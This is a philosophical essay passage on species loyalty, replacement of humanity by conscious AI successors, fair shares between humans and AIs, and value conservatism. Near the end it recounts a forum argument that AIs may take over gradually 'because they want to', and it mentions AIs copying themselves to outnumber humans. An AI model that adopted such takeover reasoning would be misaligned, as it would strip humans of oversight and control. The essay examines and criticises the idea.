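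Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thought that anyone who really did this, even for a moment, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would feel everyone's happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies on Williams's behalf that no sane person could bear so much suffering, however much happiness came with it. Even if Grau is right, a defender of impartiality may not need the observer, since a doctor can treat patients fairly without feeling all their pain.

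Williams then imagined benevolent aliens arriving on Earth. They have long experience of running peaceful societies and have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. The AI that decides by its own standards which concert halls stay open would rule us in much the same way.

Williams expected people to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", which appeals to loyalty to one's species. Williams thought we already use this ethical concept all the time but seldom put it into words, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

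The collaborators might say that they and the aliens share moral principles that any rational being could accept. But Williams pointed out that those principles might not tell two very different species how to live together, and the best the two could manage might be a non-aggression pact. The aliens might also conclude that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. Collaborators who hesitated at that point couldn't be sure, by their own standards, that their hesitation wasn't one more prejudice. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" was then the only question left to ask.

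The aliens' last plan resembles the button, but it would remove people who want to stay, which is a good reason to resist it whatever one thinks about loyalty. In a closer parallel, the aliens would persuade us to stop having children and would move in as our numbers fell. Many people would still want to resist, but it would be harder to say what the aliens were doing wrong.

### Savulescu's reply

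In *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings*, which Grau quotes, Savulescu replies that the difference Williams found between racism and the preference for humans is accidental. Racists could stop making excuses and treat race as a basic reason, and their racism would be no better. This seems right. The way people defend an attitude tells us something about them, but not whether the attitude is justified.

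Savulescu also considers species membership arbitrary, because it consists in having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed. He thinks that being a person matters instead, with capacities such as rationality and self-awareness. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon rather than carbon, he expects we would hardly care.

Grau answers that by "human being" we don't normally mean an organism with a particular genetic code. We had the idea long before anyone knew about genes, and it would include our silicon neighbours. Patrone (2013, *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*) likewise observes that people who favour enhancement tend to find nothing special about being human if it means only belonging to *Homo sapiens*. The everyday idea is a better basis for loyalty than the genetic one, but it is easier for AIs to satisfy. If silicon neighbours count as human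 because they have always lived among us, AIs who had lived among us for centuries might count too.

Savulescu also objects to Williams's view that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them. He complains that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that deliberation can change what people care about, so indifferent parents may have such a reason without realising it. Similarly, somebody who feels no loyalty to humanity may still have a reason not to press the button, if careful thought about their friends, work or language could lead them to it. But Williams's account gives no reason to anyone whom no amount of thought could move.

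If aliens tried to kill us to make a better world, Savulescu thinks we could resist out of self-interest, much as a soldier might have most reason to desert even when duty required him to fight. Grau objects that Williams was asking a different question, which was whether someone committed to universal principles could *morally* justify resistance. Self-interest gives even less reason not to press the button, since the people who press it live out their lives. Savulescu allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. Singer says that if removing our species really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should side with what is right and not with our tribe. Neither remark settles the button case, where the successors are only somewhat better off and no great misery is at stake.

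### What separates loyalty from racism

Savulescu's point about racists who make no excuses still needs an answer. The forum writer compares preferring humans to preferring one's own family, but this doesn't answer the point, because racists often compare their race to a family too.

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) look for a kind of partiality that could be defended even though racial partiality can't. If you can save either your brother or two strangers from drowning, most people think you may save your brother. But you couldn't defend saving one stranger instead of two by saying that the one was of your race. The philosopher John Cottingham would explain the difference by saying that partiality to family helps people flourish, and so does giving up racial partiality. Pugh and colleagues worry that racism would then become acceptable if circumstances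 changed and it helped people flourish. They consider a firmer explanation, that partiality is justified when it comes from a relationship that is valuable for its own sake.

Pugh and colleagues suggest that, for humanity, this relationship might be a shared history, since only other humans took part in the history through which we developed the capacities that set us apart from other animals. They test the idea by imagining a fire from which you can save either a human or a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person. If the human is permanently unconscious, they think you must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they think you may save the human. Partiality can therefore break a tie, but our duties to persons of every kind come first. They add that Scheffler, who later made love of humanity one of his reasons for wanting future generations, was sceptical about this kind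 of partiality.

To tell whether an attitude is prejudice, it is better to look at how it leads us to treat other people than to rely on shared history alone, since nationalists and racists constantly appeal to shared history too. Racists deny others the jobs, votes, homes and safety to which they have an equal claim, but people can want their language and customs to continue without denying anyone these things. Welsh-speaking villagers can run their own school and hope that their grandchildren will sing in Welsh without wronging their neighbours. Their love of Welsh would not excuse refusing to rent a house to a black family.

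Williams noticed that critically minded people often approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones, but he did not settle on a reason. One likely reason is that dominant groups can more easily harm others by favoring their own members.

People who leave the button alone pass this test easily, because the AIs they decline to create don't exist and have no claim to anything. Somebody who complains that immigrants are replacing his race wants to exclude people who exist, even if he says he only wants to preserve his own kind, and a skin colour isn't a valuable thing that needs preserving. Williams mentions another difference. Human groups can merge by having children together, and the descendants of both groups then carry something on, but humans and aliens could not combine in that way.

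Humans might find the test harder to pass later. If conscious AIs existed, people who insisted against good evidence that the AIs felt nothing would be acting much like the racists who invented claims about intelligence to protect their position. Williams thought that anyone who met intelligent aliens and asked only how *we* should treat *them* would have badly underestimated the problem, and humans would similarly owe an answer to AIs that could argue about their own treatment.

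### When the successors already exist

Cohen's principle would protect conscious AIs as soon as they existed. In the earlier example, existence adds 10 to a human world worth 100. If humans and AIs both exist and only one group can continue, the AIs' world, worth 105, gets the same bonus, so it is still worth more, at 115 to 110. If the bonus were instead 20% of each world's value, the human world would be worth 120 and the AIs' world 126, so the gap would grow from 5 to 6.

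Particular valuing therefore protects humanity against slightly better successors only until those successors arrive. After that, people would have to rely on their love of humanity as their own, or on their rights. So it is important to settle whether humanity and such AIs can both continue before creating them. Williams's pact, under which two species coexist at a distance, would be one way to avoid choosing between them.

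Bader describes a further trap. Suppose humans could hand over to AIs whose world would be worth 108, or to better ones whose world would be worth 112. Only the second group offers a gain of more than 10, so people should hand over to that group or not at all. But if they create the first group by mistake, its world counts for 118 once it exists, and it would be wrong to replace it with the better one. A civilisation that meant to hand over would therefore have a strong reason to wait until it could create the successors it wanted.

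Bader also considers a case in which AIs are certain to replace us and we can choose only the date. It isn't clear what Cohen would advise. Cherishing humanity might commit us to delay, but delay might fail to respect the AIs, whose existence is equally certain. Most people would surely choose delay, which suggests that they value humanity partly because it is theirs.

### Sharing the future

Someone can refuse to be replaced and still be willing to share. Fellows who won't close All Souls have no reason to stop another college from opening across the road. Likewise, people could decline to press the button but create some conscious AIs anyway, if there were room for both humans and AIs.

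If AI successors were persons, loyalty to humanity would justify only a limited preference for humans. Pugh and colleagues cite the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that species membership, even if it mattered, would let us do only "marginally more" for our own kind, without reducing what we owe to others. This might permit a rescuer in a power shortage to keep one human alive instead of one AI, but it would not permit a town to switch off a thousand AIs to heat its swimming pool. Cohen would agree, since he didn't think conserving valuable things could justify injustice.

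Fair shares would be hard to work out. If an AI could copy itself in an afternoon, giving each person, human or AI, an equal share would soon leave humans with almost nothing. People could reasonably ask the AIs to agree to limits on copying, or to set aside enough land and energy for human life to continue. That would be a claim to part of the future, and claiming all of it for humans would need a much stronger argument than anything in Cohen or Scheffler.

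In the forum discussion of successionism, the critic who objected to goals held without justification also argued that if people may be possessive about their own slice of the universe, AIs may be just as possessive about everything within reach. If all of us may pursue our own desires, researchers may build powerful AIs because they want to, and the AIs may then take over because they want to. This need not violate anyone's property rights if humans lose power gradually. The critic concluded that appealing to our own desires amounts to "might makes right", where humans happen to have the might because they already exist. But if we instead say what makes a future valuable, we have to admit that replacing humans might be best.

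The first half of this is a good objection to anyone who defends humanity by appealing to desire alone. It also raises a problem for Williams's closing question, because the aliens could ask one another which side they were on and give the opposite answer. If neither side could appeal to anything else, only strength would decide between them.

Value conservatives can accept the second half, since they reject only the idea that any improvement, however small, is enough. Their principle gives a small, defenceless community the same claim to continue as a powerful one, and both have to respect the claims of others. If conscious AIs had lived on Earth first and could die out in comfort to make room for somewhat happier humans, the principle would give the AIs a reason to stay.
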